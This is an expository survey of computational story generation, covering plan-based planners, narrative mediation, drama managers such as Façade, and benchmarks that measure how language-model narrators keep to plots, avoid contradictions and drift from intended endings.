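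Porteous and Cavazza demonstrated the method on the James Bond novel *Goldfinger*, with the goal that Bond defuses a bomb at Fort Knox. Without further instructions, the planner produced only actions that led to the bomb. They then required Bond to beat Goldfinger at golf at some point and to seduce Goldfinger's assistant, Jill Masterson. Before the seduction, he had to receive his mission and beat Goldfinger at cards. Their program handled these requirements in four steps:

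1. Find the required facts that have no unmet predecessors. At first these were the mission, the card game and the golf game.
2. Ask an ordinary planner to achieve any one of them.
3. Add the resulting actions to the story, update the state of the world, and repeat until no required facts remain.
4. Plan from there to the ending.

The planner solved each subproblem in under half a second on average, fast enough for interactive stories. One *Goldfinger* variant, which followed the main outline of the novel, had 42 actions. The researchers judged the results by examining sample plots and did not test them on readers.

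This fast method can fail even when a different beginning would have worked, because the program fixes each stretch of the story before it plans the next, and the published algorithm has no step for revising an earlier stretch. For example, a character might die in an early stretch and be needed in a later one. Unlike UNIVERSE, the program outputs nothing until it has reached the ending, so if it hits a dead end, it produces no story rather than an unfinished one.

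### What the guarantee covers

If the initial state and the actions are described correctly, and the planner returns a plan, then carrying out that plan makes the author goal true. IPOCL also guarantees that every deliberate action serves some character's goal, and CPOCL relaxes this so that some of those goals can fail. None of these planners is guaranteed to find a plan in the time and memory available.

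A planner also does not check that its action descriptions are right. In Riedl and Young's *Aladdin* domain, two characters can marry if they are alive, in the same place and in love with each other. The rule does not require them to be single, so a plan in which Jasmine marries Aladdin and then Jafar could pass every test, even if the author wanted a world without bigamy. The tower example has a similar gap. Lock does not require the jailer to be free, so the princess could lock up the knight from inside her own cell.

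Guaranteeing the ending does not guarantee an interesting story. Cardona-Rivera and colleagues stress that researchers have to test for interest with audiences, because the plan does not show a story's effects on people's minds. The order of telling matters too. In POCL's *Aladdin*, Jafar falls in love with Jasmine only after the genie has died, just before the wedding. The plan allows this because it only requires him to fall in love before the wedding.

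The guarantee also does not cover the text written from the plan. Riedl and Young used simple templates to turn their plans into text, which kept it close to the plan but produced flat sentences such as "The dragon is dead." A more fluent writer, human or machine, could depart from a correct plan, for example by leaving the king alive when the plan requires his death.

### What it costs

The number of partial plans to search grows quickly because each choice multiplies it. In IPOCL, adding one event can produce up to *b*(*e* + 1)ᵃ alternatives, where *b* is the number of ways to fill the event's roles, *e* is the number of its effects and *a* is the number of characters who perform it deliberately. Each of those characters may be acting to achieve any one of the effects, or none. In *Aladdin*, the wedding can take place in two locations, has six effects and involves two willing characters,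 so the first choice has 2 × 7² = 98 alternatives. The average choice had only about 6.56, but the finished plan was 82 choices deep.

IPOCL generated 1,857,373 partial plans and took about 12.3 hours to find this 13-event story, although memory management accounted for 11.6 of those hours. Riedl and Young also had to list acceptable goals for each character and heavily penalise plans that used any others, because the program ran out of memory with only a general-purpose scoring rule. IPOCL can in principle discover characters' goals for itself, but the list and penalties narrowed its options considerably in this test.

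*A Good Story Is One in a Million* (Siler and Ware, 2020) counted possible stories in five standard test domains, including *Aladdin*, which had too many to count in full. In one of the smaller domains, the number of possible stories kept growing exponentially with the maximum length, partly because characters could walk back and forth indefinitely. In another domain, the author's goal is for the player to obtain some medicine. Most stories that reached this goal also gave every character a reason to act, but most stories that gave every character a reason to act did not reach the goal. In that domain, at least, simulating sensible characters and waiting for the right ending would waste a lot of work.

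Later planners are much faster. Cardona-Rivera and colleagues report that in 2012 Patrik Haslum translated IPOCL's *Aladdin* problem into a form that ordinary planners could solve, and one of them ran about a thousand times faster than IPOCL. A speed-up of that size would cut a 12.3-hour run to under a minute. But the translation can make a problem exponentially larger, and the speed-up does not carry over to every story. A later planner called Glaive guides its search with estimates based on characters' goals. It was about a thousand times faster than a standard planner working on the translated problem.

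Someone still has to describe the story world. The *Aladdin* domain needed 11 types of action, each with its own preconditions and effects, and a full list of starting facts. A story about a hospital or a shipwreck would need new actions and facts. Wang and Kreminski (2024), in *Guiding and Diversifying LLM-Based Story Generation*, describe such domains as notoriously laborious to write and say that their detail ties a planner to a narrow type of story. The way researchers write domains narrows the stories further. According to Siler and Ware, most begin with a plot in mind and choose the actions and starting facts so that the planner will produce it. The planner may then find variations that the researchers did not foresee, but it can build them only from the actions they supplied.

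## Keeping a plot on course when other people act in it

A planner's guarantee holds only if the characters carry out the plan. In an interactive story, a person plays one of those characters, usually without knowing the plan. Riedl and Bulitko (2013), in *Interactive Narrative*, imagine someone who plays Hamlet and kills Claudius in the first act. The play doesn't specify what the other characters should do then, or whether the story can continue.

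A player can do this kind of damage by accident. *Proactive Mediation in Plan-Based Narrative Environments* (Harris, 2005) describes a crime story in which a thief is due to steal the player's car. The player hears about car thefts on the radio and locks the doors. If thieves in this story world can only enter unlocked cars, the planned story fails. Telling the player about the theft in advance would solve the problem but spoil the surprise.

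### Narrative mediation

Riedl, Saretto and Young described a way of handling such actions in 2003, called narrative mediation. Young's research group used it in Mimesis and then Zocalo, two systems that run stories in virtual worlds. The system first plans a complete story, including the actions it needs from the player. During play, it compares each of the player's commands with the plan before carrying it out. Harris divides the player's actions into three kinds:

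- A constituent action matches an event that the plan assigns to the player, at a time when the plan allows it.
- A consistent action is not in the plan but does no harm to it.
- An exceptional action would undo a condition that a later event needs.

The system finds exceptional actions by applying the planner's test for threats to the causal links in force. A link is in force when its first event has happened and its second has not. The planner could remove a threat by reordering events, but the system cannot reorder a player's actions.

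Suppose the player in the tower story is the knight, and the cast also includes a captain of the guard. The story must still end with the princess locked up and the king dead. The plan is that the king locks up the princess, and then the knight kills him.

| The player's action | Effect on the causal links in force | Kind |
|---|---|---|
| The knight walks in the garden | None | Consistent |
| The knight kills the king after the princess's imprisonment | Harms none, and the plan calls for it | Constituent |
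| The knight kills the king before the princess's imprisonment | Undoes "the king is alive", which Lock needs | Exceptional |

If the player attacks the king too early, the system can respond by intervention or by accommodation. Intervention replaces the action with a similar one that has different effects. For example, the sword misses, or the captain catches the knight's arm, and the original plan continues.

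Accommodation lets the king die and makes a new plan from that point. Half of the ending is already in place, but the princess is free and the king can't lock her up. The planner can give his role to the captain, who arrests her on suspicion of plotting the murder. Without the captain, the princess would be the only possible jailer under the system's control, which would bring back the senseless story of a woman who locks herself in a tower.

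The system cannot accommodate every death. Suppose the knight tries to kill the princess before she is imprisoned, and the rules require a prisoner to be alive. The author goal names the princess, so no one can take her place and the system has to intervene. If the goal had only required someone to be in the tower, another character could have filled the role. A less specific goal therefore gives the system more ways to reach the ending.

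Making a new plan during play can take too long, so Zocalo prepares its responses beforehand. For each point in the plan, it finds the player actions that would disrupt the plan and stores a ranked list of responses to each. The player may disrupt a replacement plan too, so each one needs its own lists, and the plans together form a tree of possible stories.

Harris uses Indiana Jones to show how accommodation can complicate a plot. Jones is supposed to swap a golden idol for a bag of sand. If the player grabs the idol without making the swap, the system can have a colleague seize his wrist. It could instead let him take the idol, release the boulder and have him run out of the temple. This is a small change unless the story also needs a second artefact from inside. In that case, the new plan must include a way back in, because the boulder blocks the entrance.

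### When the response comes too late

According to Harris, the method's main weakness is that it intervenes only when the player attempts the harmful action. For example, a player might besiege a castle, capture its lord and try to kill him, but every sword stroke misses. By then the player has spent a long time on something the system was never going to allow.

Harris's alternative, proactive mediation, uses a separate program to predict what the player is planning. In one example, a spaceship crew is stranded on a planet where the plot requires them to find an artefact, but the player starts repairing the ship. The system can change the story during the repairs instead of stopping the launch at the last moment. It can also change the world directly, for instance by locking a door that no character has touched. Harris warns that the steering would be obvious if, for example, a book shut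 itself whenever the player opened it. The predictions can also be wrong, because players get distracted or change their minds.

Another extension, a 2018 method by Robertson and Young, preserves everything the player has observed but can revise the rest. Fisher, Siler and Ware describe it in *Structure, Agency, and Improvisation in Human-Led Digital Interactive Narrative Exercises*. After the king's death, such a system could revise the tower story so that the captain had been his secret ally all along, and the player would notice no contradiction.

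### Drama managers and Façade

An interactive story can also rely on a drama manager, which watches the player and directs the other characters in response. Brenda Laurel described a computer playwright of this kind in her 1986 doctoral dissertation. Riedl and Bulitko credit Joseph Bates with proposing the drama manager itself in 1992. Riedl, Stern and colleagues later generalised it as the experience manager, which can also run stories for education and training.

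Peter Weyhrauch's system, MOE, chose its interventions much as a chess program chooses moves. It searched possible sequences of its own moves and the player's, and scored the complete story each would produce. The score included how logically the events were connected, how excited the player would be and how free the player would feel. MOE then made the move that led towards the better stories. Riedl and Bulitko list the moves available to managers of this type, including giving a hint, causing an event and temporarily blocking one.

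The author's goal in mediation is a condition that the final state either meets or fails, whereas in Weyhrauch's system it is a score, and several endings can score well. A king's early death might lower the score or even raise it, but it can't prevent a required ending, because the system doesn't have one.

Façade, by Michael Mateas and Andrew Stern, takes a similar approach with short scenes called beats. Mateas and Stern, in *Structuring Content in the Façade Interactive Drama Architecture*, describe it as a one-act drama that the player experiences in the first person and in real time. The player spends an evening with a couple, Grace and Trip, and can type anything to them. *Beyond Story Graphs* explains how a manager of this kind picks the next beat:

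1. It compares the effects of the available beats with the course that the story is meant to follow. In Façade, Grand Text Auto (2008) explains, that course is a curve of slowly rising tension.
2. It gives each beat a probability based on this comparison and draws one at random.
3. The characters perform the beat and adapt their behaviour to what the player does.
4. If the player strays too far from the situation that the beat assumes, the manager abandons it. Whether the beat succeeds or fails, the manager then draws another.

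If the tension is lower than the curve requires, the manager should be more likely to select a quarrel about the decorating than a friendly round of drinks. If the player walks away from the quarrel, the manager loses one beat but can raise the tension with another. This flexibility required a lot of writing, because Mateas and Stern had to prepare every beat in advance.

### How much should the system steer?

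In *Game Design as Narrative Architecture*, Jenkins quotes the game designer Ernest Adams as writing that "Interactivity is almost the opposite of narrative". In this view, a story depends on the author directing events and a game depends on the player directing them, so giving either one more control leaves the other with less.

Riedl and Bulitko describe a similar choice about how much independence to give the computer-controlled characters. In a "strong story" system, the manager controls them completely. In a "strong autonomy" system, they follow their own aims and know nothing of the plot. This is the old choice between planning and simulation. Yang, Gross and Wampfler's *Steering Narrative Agents Through a Dynamic Cognitive Framework for Guided Emergent Storytelling* still describes it as a trade-off between believable characters and keeping to the storyline.

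Fisher and colleagues tested whether people experience structure and freedom as opposites. In a university game development class, they paired students anonymously for a text game about a stolen crown. One student played an adventurer, and the other controlled the remaining characters and could make some of the adventurer's actions fail. The students communicated only through actions in the game. Both periodically rated how well the events fitted together and how free they felt to influence the story.

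In the 30 sessions with ratings, each person's two final scores were strongly correlated. The rank correlation was 0.846 for players and 0.858 for their partners, where 1 would be perfect agreement in order. This counts against the idea that people must feel less free when a story feels well structured. It does not show that steering is harmless, because the researchers did not vary the amount of steering. Someone who enjoyed a session may simply have rated everything about it highly. Players' ratings were also almost unrelated to their partners' ratings, so a story that satisfied the person in control did not necessarily satisfy the player.

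In individual sessions, players sometimes felt less free after another character detained them or one of their actions failed, but they often recovered quickly if they had another way forward. One player lost interest in the quest after other characters twice took what the player was pursuing, first a key and then the crown. The player then killed every other character and took the throne. Leaving the player something worthwhile to do next seems to matter more than whether the system blocks an action.

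### Language models as narrators

A language model can respond to almost anything a player types, so no one has to write the scenes in advance. But an ordinary one has no causal links to check the player's actions against. Ma and colleagues tested how well six models kept to a plot under these conditions, using stories based on 100 films.

They define a commitment as a fixed rule about how the story may develop, with stated conditions for satisfying and violating it. There are three types:

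- An invariant must stay true for part of the story. For example, the player remains undercover until exposed.
- An ordering commitment requires one event to precede another, such as an alliance before a betrayal.
- An achievement must come true for the story to succeed. For example, the player obtains the evidence.

The achievements correspond to an author goal, and the other two types limit how the story can reach it. Each story also has an ordered list of plot steps and a ledger of current facts, updated as the story develops. The films average about 12 commitments each.

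Gemini-2.5-Flash, a language model, acted as the player. It saw only what the character could see, and it tried to rush the plot, make premature accusations or otherwise test the limits of the story. The model under test narrated the results, with the whole list of plot steps in its context. After each response, Gemini-2.5-Flash also checked whether the narration conflicted with the ledger, a commitment or the player's action. The narrator could block an action but had to acknowledge it and explain the outcome. If a second check confirmed a conflict, the run ended. Otherwise the run continued until the narrator had satisfied every achievement or reached 100 turns.

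| Narrator | Average turns | Plot steps completed | Fact conflicts | Commitment conflicts | Conflicts with the player's action |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 32.9 | 9.9% | 40% | 24% | 31% |
| GPT-4o-mini | 24.8 | 10.6% | 64% | 32% | 11% |
| Qwen3-235B-A22B | 16.8 | 13.2% | 68% | 33% | 26% |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 15.9 | 15.4% | 55% | 32% | 23% |
| Grok-4.1-Fast | 7.9 | 12.1% | 65% | 47% | 12% |
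| Kimi-K2.5 | 2.9 | 10.3% | 66% | 54% | 11% |

The last three columns give the share of runs with each kind of conflict, and one response could cause more than one kind. GPT-5.2 lasted longest, but only 42% of its stories were still running after 20 turns. Of all 600 runs, 3.5% reached 100 turns without a conflict. In a typical failure, the ledger for *Zombieland* recorded that two characters had not met, but the narrator described them as having driven together for days.

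A narrator can last more turns by advancing the plot slowly. DeepSeek-V3.2 completed more of the plot than GPT-5.2 in about half as many turns. Because the test stops at the first conflict, it mainly measures consistency errors and can't show whether a narrator would have recovered and reached the ending. The newest models tested date from early 2026, so current ones may do better.

The hostile player caused only part of the difficulty. When Ma and colleagues gave GPT-4o-mini a cooperative player, its average run grew from 22 turns to 46, and 19 runs reached the limit, up from 3. But none of the 100 runs with a cooperative player satisfied every achievement, and 81 still ended in conflict.

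Ma and colleagues also tested HiAgent, a system that gives GPT-4o-mini an organised memory. Commitment conflicts fell from 26% of runs to 4%, but conflicts with the player's action rose from 13% to 38%. They suspect that the memory loses details when it summarises what the player did. Part of the rise may also be because each run stops at its first conflict, so a narrator that avoids one kind has more time to run into another. Even so, HiAgent often kept to the plot's rules but failed to respond properly to the player.

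Other recent systems add some of the older techniques to language models. In *SNAP*, Bang, Kim and Oh (2026) divide a story into cells with explicit plans so that varied user input does not pull the model away from its scenario. In *NARRA-Gym for Evaluating Interactive Narrative Agents*, Huang, Ma and colleagues (2026) use a pacing program, much like a drama manager, that requires changes of scene or revelations when the plot stalls and eventually forces a resolution. Their scores rate the quality of the story and the user's experience, so they do not show whether the story kept to its original aim.

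### Changing the plan, changing the goal and losing the goal

Suppose the player kills the king early and a language model is narrating. The story could continue in three ways:

- The narrator keeps the goal and changes the plan, so the captain locks up the princess.
- The author changes the goal openly. The author decides that the princess should take the throne instead, and the narrator works towards that ending.
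- The narrator loses the goal unnoticed. It describes the king's funeral, then a war over the succession, and finally the princess's coronation. No one ever decided that she should stay out of the tower.

Only the last is goal drift. The two stories that end in a coronation could have identical texts, so a reader would need a record of the goal and of who changed it to tell them apart. A system that reports it can no longer reach the ending has failed but not drifted, because it still has the goal and has compared the story with it.

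The same record shows why a surprising ending in Façade need not be drift. The manager was designed to choose scenes that give the story a certain shape of tension, not to reach a particular final event. Ma and colleagues, by contrast, fixed the commitments for the whole run, so their test does not allow for an author who changes the ending.

Counting contradictions won't reliably detect a lost goal. GPT-5.2's long *Iron Man* run barely advanced the plot, and the number of turns before its first contradiction cannot show whether the model was still working towards the ending.

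## Drift, contradiction and unfinished plot lines

Suppose a user asks a language model for a novel based on the tower story, which must end with the princess locked in the tower and the king dead. The novel can fail in four ways:

- Goal drift: the princess escapes to sea in chapter 3 and becomes a pirate. The book closes with her in command of a fleet and the king alive.
- A consistency error: the king loses his left hand in chapter 2 and draws a longbow in chapter 9, with no explanation.
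- Loss of coherence: a storm damages the chapel, the knight buys a horse and the king dreams about fish. Then the princess is in the tower and the king is dead. No event contradicts another, but none leads to another either.
- An unfinished plot line: a stranger gives the princess a sealed letter to open when the king dies. He dies, and nobody mentions the letter again.

The pirate novel can drift without contradicting itself, and the king can still die as planned after his hand grows back. The failures can also overlap. If the pirate novel opens with a prophecy that the princess will end her days in the tower, it has both drifted and left a plot line unfinished.

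A change is not a contradiction if the story explains it. *When Stories Evolve* (Chen, Li and colleagues, 2026) counts a later passage as a contradiction only if it conflicts with a fact the story has established, concerns the same thing at the same time, and does not reconcile the two. For example, a king who lost a hand can later have both hands if the story says a healer restored it.

### Set-ups and payoffs

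Unfinished plot lines are harder to detect because the evidence is something missing. *Codified Foreshadowing-Payoff Text Generation* (Yun, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) breaks each promise to the reader into a set-up, a trigger and a payoff. In *The Hound of the Baskervilles*, the set-up is that Sir Henry's boot disappears from his hotel. The trigger comes when the investigation reveals a hound and a villain who needs Sir Henry's scent. The payoff is the explanation that the thief wanted the boot to train the hound. A story can omit the payoff, or spoil the suspense by delivering it before the trigger.

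Yun and colleagues cut off book summaries just before a known payoff and asked language models to write the next sentence. A judge model scored each sentence 1 if it implied the original payoff, 0.5 if it was neutral and 0 if it contradicted it. With ordinary prompts, GPT-4.1-mini averaged 0.569 and Claude Haiku 4.5 averaged 0.657, not far above the score for a neutral sentence. When the prompt also supplied the pending payoff, the averages rose to 0.911 and 0.940.

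Much of that rise is unsurprising, since the prompt now contained the answer. A sensible payoff that differs from the book's also scores neutral at best. The low scores therefore show that models seldom arrived at the original author's payoff, but they may still have resolved the plot line in another way.

In a harder test, the models received each story a little at a time and had to recognise when a payoff arrived. GPT-4.1-mini did this in 58% of cases when the prompt described the set-ups. It identified the payoff too early 235 times and too late 17 times.

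### Counting contradictions

ConStory-Bench, the test by Li and colleagues that includes the moonlit-quad story, counts errors in finished stories. Of its 2,000 prompts, 395 fix the ending in that way, 751 supply only a minimal premise, 432 an opening to continue and 422 an outline to expand. The 19 types of error fall into five groups:

| Group | Number of types | Examples |
|---|---|---|
| Timeline and plot | 6 | Conflicting dates, effects without causes, abandoned plot elements |
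| Characters | 4 | Forgotten relationships, unexplained changes in skill |
| World and setting | 3 | Broken rules of magic, a city that changes location |
| Facts and details | 3 | Changes in eye colour, names or quantities |
| Narration and style | 3 | Unexplained shifts in viewpoint or tone |

The checking program uses a language model, o4-mini, to search each story for passages that might conflict, one group of errors at a time. It then compares the passages in pairs to identify contradictions. For each contradiction, it must quote the text and explain the conflict so that a person can check the result.

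Longer stories offer more chances for error, so Li and colleagues divide the number of errors *e* by the number of words *w*, in units of 10,000:

Consistency error density = *e* / (*w* / 10,000)

Two errors in an 8,000-word story give a density of 2.5. A model's score is the average over its stories, and lower is better. These are some of the results:

| Model | Error density | Average words per story | Average errors per story |
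|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 (with reasoning) | 0.113 | 9,050 | 0.09 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 0.520 | 8,929 | 0.37 |
| GLM-4.6 | 0.528 | 4,949 | 0.18 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2-Exp | 0.541 | 3,724 | 0.15 |
| GPT-4o | 0.711 | 1,241 | 0.09 |
| Kimi K2 (September 2025) | 1.300 | 3,227 | 0.34 |
| MiniMax-M1 | 3.447 | 1,442 | 0.38 |

GPT-5 had less than half the error density of any other model tested, or about one reported error per 88,000 words. All these models date from 2025 or earlier, so the figures are for an older generation.

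GPT-4o made as few errors per story as GPT-5, but its stories were about a seventh as long. Error density corrects for length but doesn't penalise GPT-4o for ignoring the request for at least 8,000 words. Li and colleagues therefore also rank the models on each prompt by *w*/(1 + *e*), which favours long stories with few errors. A long, consistent story with the wrong ending would still rank highly.

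Most models had their highest density on prompts that give only a minimal premise. GPT-5's density was highest on prompts that fix the ending, at 0.188 compared with 0.07 to 0.11 on the others. This may be because a story can also contradict the ending it was given.

### Where the errors occur

The number of errors grew roughly linearly with story length. The correlation was 0.973 for DeepSeek-V3.2-Exp and 0.478 for Claude Sonnet 4.5, where 1 would be a perfect straight line. Errors would grow this way if each page were about equally likely to contain one, so the growth alone does not show that a model gets worse as a story goes on.

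Li and colleagues report that contradictions cluster between 40% and 60% of the way through a story, but their own averages fit this only loosely. Of the seven error types whose positions they list, six average between 34% and 49%, and only two of those are above 40%. The seventh, shifts in viewpoint, averages 12%. An average near the middle is also weak evidence of a cluster, because errors spread evenly through a story would average 50%.

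The distance between a fact and its contradiction varied with the type of error. It averaged 31% of the story's length for geographical errors (about 2,500 words in an 8,000-word story), 30% for conflicting dates and seasons, and under 5% for shifts in viewpoint. Checking neighbouring paragraphs could therefore catch many viewpoint errors but would miss a typical geographical one.

Passages with errors also had higher entropy, a measure of how uncertain a model is about its next token:

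*H* = −Σ *p*ᵢ log₂ *p*ᵢ

*p*ᵢ is the probability of each candidate token, and *H* is measured in bits. If one token is certain, *H* is 0. Two equally likely tokens give 1 bit, and four give 2 bits. In the earlier example, where the next word was *door* with 60% probability, *letter* with 30% and *window* with 10%, *H* is about 1.3 bits.

Li and colleagues averaged entropy over the tokens in stories by two open models. For Qwen3-4B, the average was 1.07 bits overall and 1.28 bits in passages with errors, which is 19% higher. For the larger Qwen3-30B, it was 12% higher in passages with errors, at 1.28 bits compared with 1.14 overall.

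A writing program could check its work whenever entropy passes a threshold, but the averages do not show how many errors this would catch. Entropy can also be high because the story could continue in many good ways, as at the start of a new scene, so the program would sometimes stop to check text that has no errors.

### How accurate is the checker?

To validate the checker, Li and colleagues had a language model write 200 stories with 1,000 planted errors. The checker found 55% of the errors, and 88% of its reports were correct. Two professional web novelists found 17% of the errors according to the paper's text, or an average of 14% according to its table. The novelists earned $1 a story and finished all 200 within two days, so a reader with more time would probably do better.

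If the checker performs as well on unplanted errors as on planted ones, GPT-5's true error density would be about 0.18. The models' ranking would stay the same if the checker misses a similar share of each model's errors.

The checker also raises false alarms. Li and colleagues acknowledge that it cannot distinguish a mistake from a deliberate surprise. If the captain who weeps over the king's body in chapter 5 turns out to have poisoned him, the checker may report an error.

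Even one of the published examples of the checker's work is doubtful. A narrator says they started hitchhiking at 21, ten years before the millennium, and later says they have been doing it for about six years. The checker treated the first statement as meaning ten years of hitchhiking, but the two statements are consistent if the conversation takes place around 1996.

### Why the measure fails on very long stories

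Dividing by length is supposed to make short and long stories comparable. Wan and Chen found that it stops working well beyond 10,000 words. They had a judge model read complete stories by an early version of their writing system, with these results:

| Story length in words | Contradictions reported per story | Contradictions per 10,000 words |
|---|---|---|
| 20,000 | 3.7 | 1.78 |
| 50,000 | 6.8 | 1.32 |
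| 100,000 | 9.3 | 0.91 |

The stories became five times as long, but the judge reported only two and a half times as many contradictions. Wan and Chen conclude that the judge can't list every error in such a long text, so the rate of reported contradictions relative to length falls even if the writing is no better.

ConStory-Bench's published code adds to the problem by counting how many of the 19 error types occur in a story, rather than how many errors there are. A novel in which ten characters change eye colour therefore scores the same as one in which a single character does, and no story can score above 19. By this count, error density fell even faster, from 1.47 at 20,000 words to 0.50 at 100,000.

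Wan and Chen correct for length by having the judge read the whole story but report a contradiction only if the later of the two passages falls in roughly the last 10,000 words. They then divide the number of reported contradictions by the number of words in that final stretch. In a 100,000-word novel of 40 chapters, the stretch covers the last four. If a king loses a hand in chapter 2, using it in chapter 38 counts as an error, but using it only in chapter 12 doesn't. The corrected score is comparable across lengths, but it describes the end of a story and could miss a middle full of contradictions.

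The correction works only if the judge can detect a conflict with a fact from 90,000 words earlier. To test this, Wan and Chen planted 120 contradictions in stories of various lengths, and the judge detected every one, including pairs about 101,000 words apart. In an earlier trial, a weaker judge detected 93% of the contradictions in shorter stories but only 53% in those of 50,000 words or more. The planted statements were blunt, so the result may not hold for subtle errors. The judge also flagged a contradiction of the expected type in 25% of control cases, where the two planted statements agreed. It listed each planted contradiction under about four types on average, which inflates the count.

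Abandoned plot elements are an exception to the correction. The judge looks for them throughout the story, because they can begin anywhere, but still divides their number by the length of the final stretch, which exaggerates their rate in longer stories. In stories that GPT-5.6 Luna wrote with Wan and Chen's system, abandoned plot elements rose from 15% of all reported errors at 10,000 words to 26% at 100,000.

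These scores cannot be compared with the original ones, because Wan and Chen used a different judge from Li and colleagues (DeepSeek-V4-Pro instead of o4-mini) and gave it different instructions. Wan and Chen measured a density of 6.2 when DeepSeek-V4-Flash wrote 10,000-word stories in a single pass, over eleven times the 0.541 that Li and colleagues reported for the older DeepSeek-V3.2-Exp. The newer model is unlikely to be that much worse. In a trial on 20 stories, Wan and Chen nearly tripled the number of reports just by changing the instructions to mark every chapter for checking instead of none.

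### Can models find plot holes?

All these counts rely on a language model to recognise contradictions. *Finding Flawed Fictions* (Sclar, Tsvetkov and Ahuja, 2025) tested that ability directly. It lists unresolved storylines as a type of plot hole but tests only for continuity errors. A statement is a continuity error if everything else that is true in the story implies that the statement is false. A classic case is Dr Watson's war wound, which Conan Doyle put in different parts of the body in different Sherlock Holmes stories.

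They made their test stories by editing old fairy tales, myths and other short fiction:

1. A language model divides a story into three acts and lists the facts that the first act establishes.
2. It picks a fact of moderate importance and rewrites the whole story as if that fact were false.
3. A program joins the original first act to the rewritten second and third acts.
4. A language model discards stories in which the change causes no contradiction, and at least three people check each of the rest.

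This produced 207 flawed stories, which the researchers mixed with 207 unaltered ones. Claude 3.5 Sonnet sorted 76% of them correctly, where guessing would give 50%. A group of English undergraduates also scored 76% on a sample of 50. On stories averaging 2,700 words, the best model, o1, scored 61%. These models date from 2024 and early 2025, and Wan and Chen's more recent judge did much better at finding blunt contradictions in far longer texts.

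Models mistook a character's bluff for a continuity error, lost count of who was still alive and flagged magic in fairy tales as an error. People rarely made such errors of reasoning and mostly overlooked details instead.

Sclar and colleagues then used Claude 3.5 Sonnet, with a second check on its findings, to look for continuity errors in stories and in models' retellings of them in a modern setting. It flagged an error in 14% of the originals, 27% of the retellings by Claude 3.5 Haiku and 53% of those by GPT-4o-mini. Some of these must be false alarms, but the rate of false alarms on the originals is too low to explain the increase.

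Summaries also had more errors, and one error shows how leaving out an event can create a contradiction. In the original tale, a dragon falls asleep for a year, his brothers wake him, and he chases a prince. Claude 3.5 Haiku's summary left out the brothers, so the dragon, who should still be asleep, chases the prince. A story planner would have caught this, because the dragon must be awake to chase the prince and no event in the summary wakes him.

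### Consistency without progress

A writer can avoid contradictions by letting very little happen. To expose this, Chen and colleagues built WSE-bench, which scores interactive stories in three separate ways. Each story has up to 20 steps, and at each one a fixed rule chooses the player's next action from a list that the model has offered. The three scores run from 0 to 100:

- Coverage is the percentage of the planned steps that the system manages to write.
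- Consistency is the estimated percentage of stories still free of contradictions at each step, averaged over the steps. If half the stories first go wrong at step 11 and the rest never do, the score is 75.
- Richness combines how often something important happens with how varied those developments are. The formula is 100√(*QB*), where *Q* is the frequency and *B* the variety, each between 0 and 1.

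Some stories stop early because a program fails. The estimate includes each of these stories up to the point where it stops and does not count the missing part as good or bad.

Chen and colleagues tested 12 models on 42 opening situations, with 12 ways of dividing the work among copies of the model. No current model was best on all three scores. GPT-5.6-sol had the highest average consistency, at 99.0, and wrote 97.6% of its steps. DeepSeek-V4-Pro had the highest richness, at 68.0, but was less consistent. Grok-4.3 completed almost as many steps as GPT-5.6-sol, but its richness was only 40.8.

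Changes to the system often raised one score and lowered another. When each character had its own copy of the model to propose actions, richness rose by 14.6 points on average across the six newest models, while consistency fell by 2.7 points.

Short tests can make a system look better than it is. A 10-step test would have missed 56% of the contradictions that appeared by step 20 in the six newest models, and 37% in the other six, all from the Qwen family.

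Even a perfect score on all three would not show that a model can keep to an aim. WSE-bench has no required ending and does not count a player's failed attempt as an error, so the pirate princess example could score very well.

### Which measures test for the stated aim?

To measure goal drift, a test has to contain a goal and compare the text with it. Few of these tests do both:

| Measure | What it records | Does it test for a stated aim? |
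|---|---|---|
| ConStory-Bench (Li and colleagues) | Contradictions and abandoned plot elements, by length | No, though some prompts fix the ending |
| Corrected density (Wan and Chen) | The same errors, mostly near the end of the story | No |
| Plot-hole detection (Sclar and colleagues) | Whether a model recognises a continuity error | No |
| WSE-bench (Chen and colleagues) | Steps written, first contradiction, new developments | No |
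| Payoff tests (Yun and colleagues) | Whether a set-up leads to the original payoff | Only for promises made within the story |
| WritingBench, as used by Wan and Chen | Quality on five criteria drawn from the prompt | Partly |
| Achievement checks (Ma and colleagues) | Whether the story reaches its required outcomes | Yes |

WritingBench is a test in which a judge model turns each request into five criteria and scores the story from 1 to 10 on each. One prompt asked for a story told entirely in dialogue, and one of its criteria was whether the story kept to that rule. That criterion tests for a stated aim, but the final score is the average of all five, so a story could score 2 for breaking the rule and 10 on everything else and still average 8.4.

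Ma and colleagues come closest to directly testing whether a story keeps to its aim. After each turn, their judge model marks every required achievement as pending or satisfied and cites the facts or plot steps that support the decision. Only a few runs satisfied every achievement. But a run ends at its first contradiction, so the success rate depends on avoiding contradictions as well as keeping to the aim.

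The 395 ConStory-Bench prompts that fix an ending could be used for a separate test of whether stories reach that ending. A judge would check whether the final scene meets each requested condition and ignore contradictions elsewhere. For the tower novel, the judge would check only whether the princess is locked in the tower and whether the king is dead.

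## Why long outputs drift from their aim

Checking a story's ending can show that it missed its aim, but not why. Researchers have proposed four main explanations: language models may be unable to look ahead, an instruction may lose influence as more text follows it, small errors may compound, and models may see too few long outputs in training. Several of these can be true at once, but they would cause drift in different places.

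*The Horizon Gap* (Chen, Wang and Qu, 2026) distinguishes tasks that are long because they need many steps from contexts that are long because they hold a lot of text. A model can work through a task of many steps with a short context if a program summarises the earlier work. Instructions fade because the context is long, whereas errors compound because the task has many steps.

### Can a language model look ahead?

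In The Gradient, Riedl described language models as backward-looking. They could not build towards something later in the story, he wrote in 2021, "except by accident". His argument can be set out like this:

1. A language model chooses each token using only the text so far.
2. Its calculation therefore contains nothing about text that it has not yet written.
3. To reach a chosen ending reliably, a writer must pick early events for the sake of later ones.
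4. A language model therefore reaches a chosen ending only by accident.

A model that sees only the text so far can still have information about later text, because predicting the next word well can require a guess about the words after it. Hanna and Ameisen (2026), in *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale*, asked models to continue "Someone who handles financial records is". The right next word is *an* because *accountant* comes after it. They tested five Qwen-3 models with 0.6 to 14 billion parameters, the adjustable numbers inside a model. When *an* was correct, the largest model chose it more than 80% of the time, while the two smallest always wrote *a*. Inside the larger models, activity representing *accountant* made *an* more likely, and suppressing that activity made the models worse at choosing *an*.

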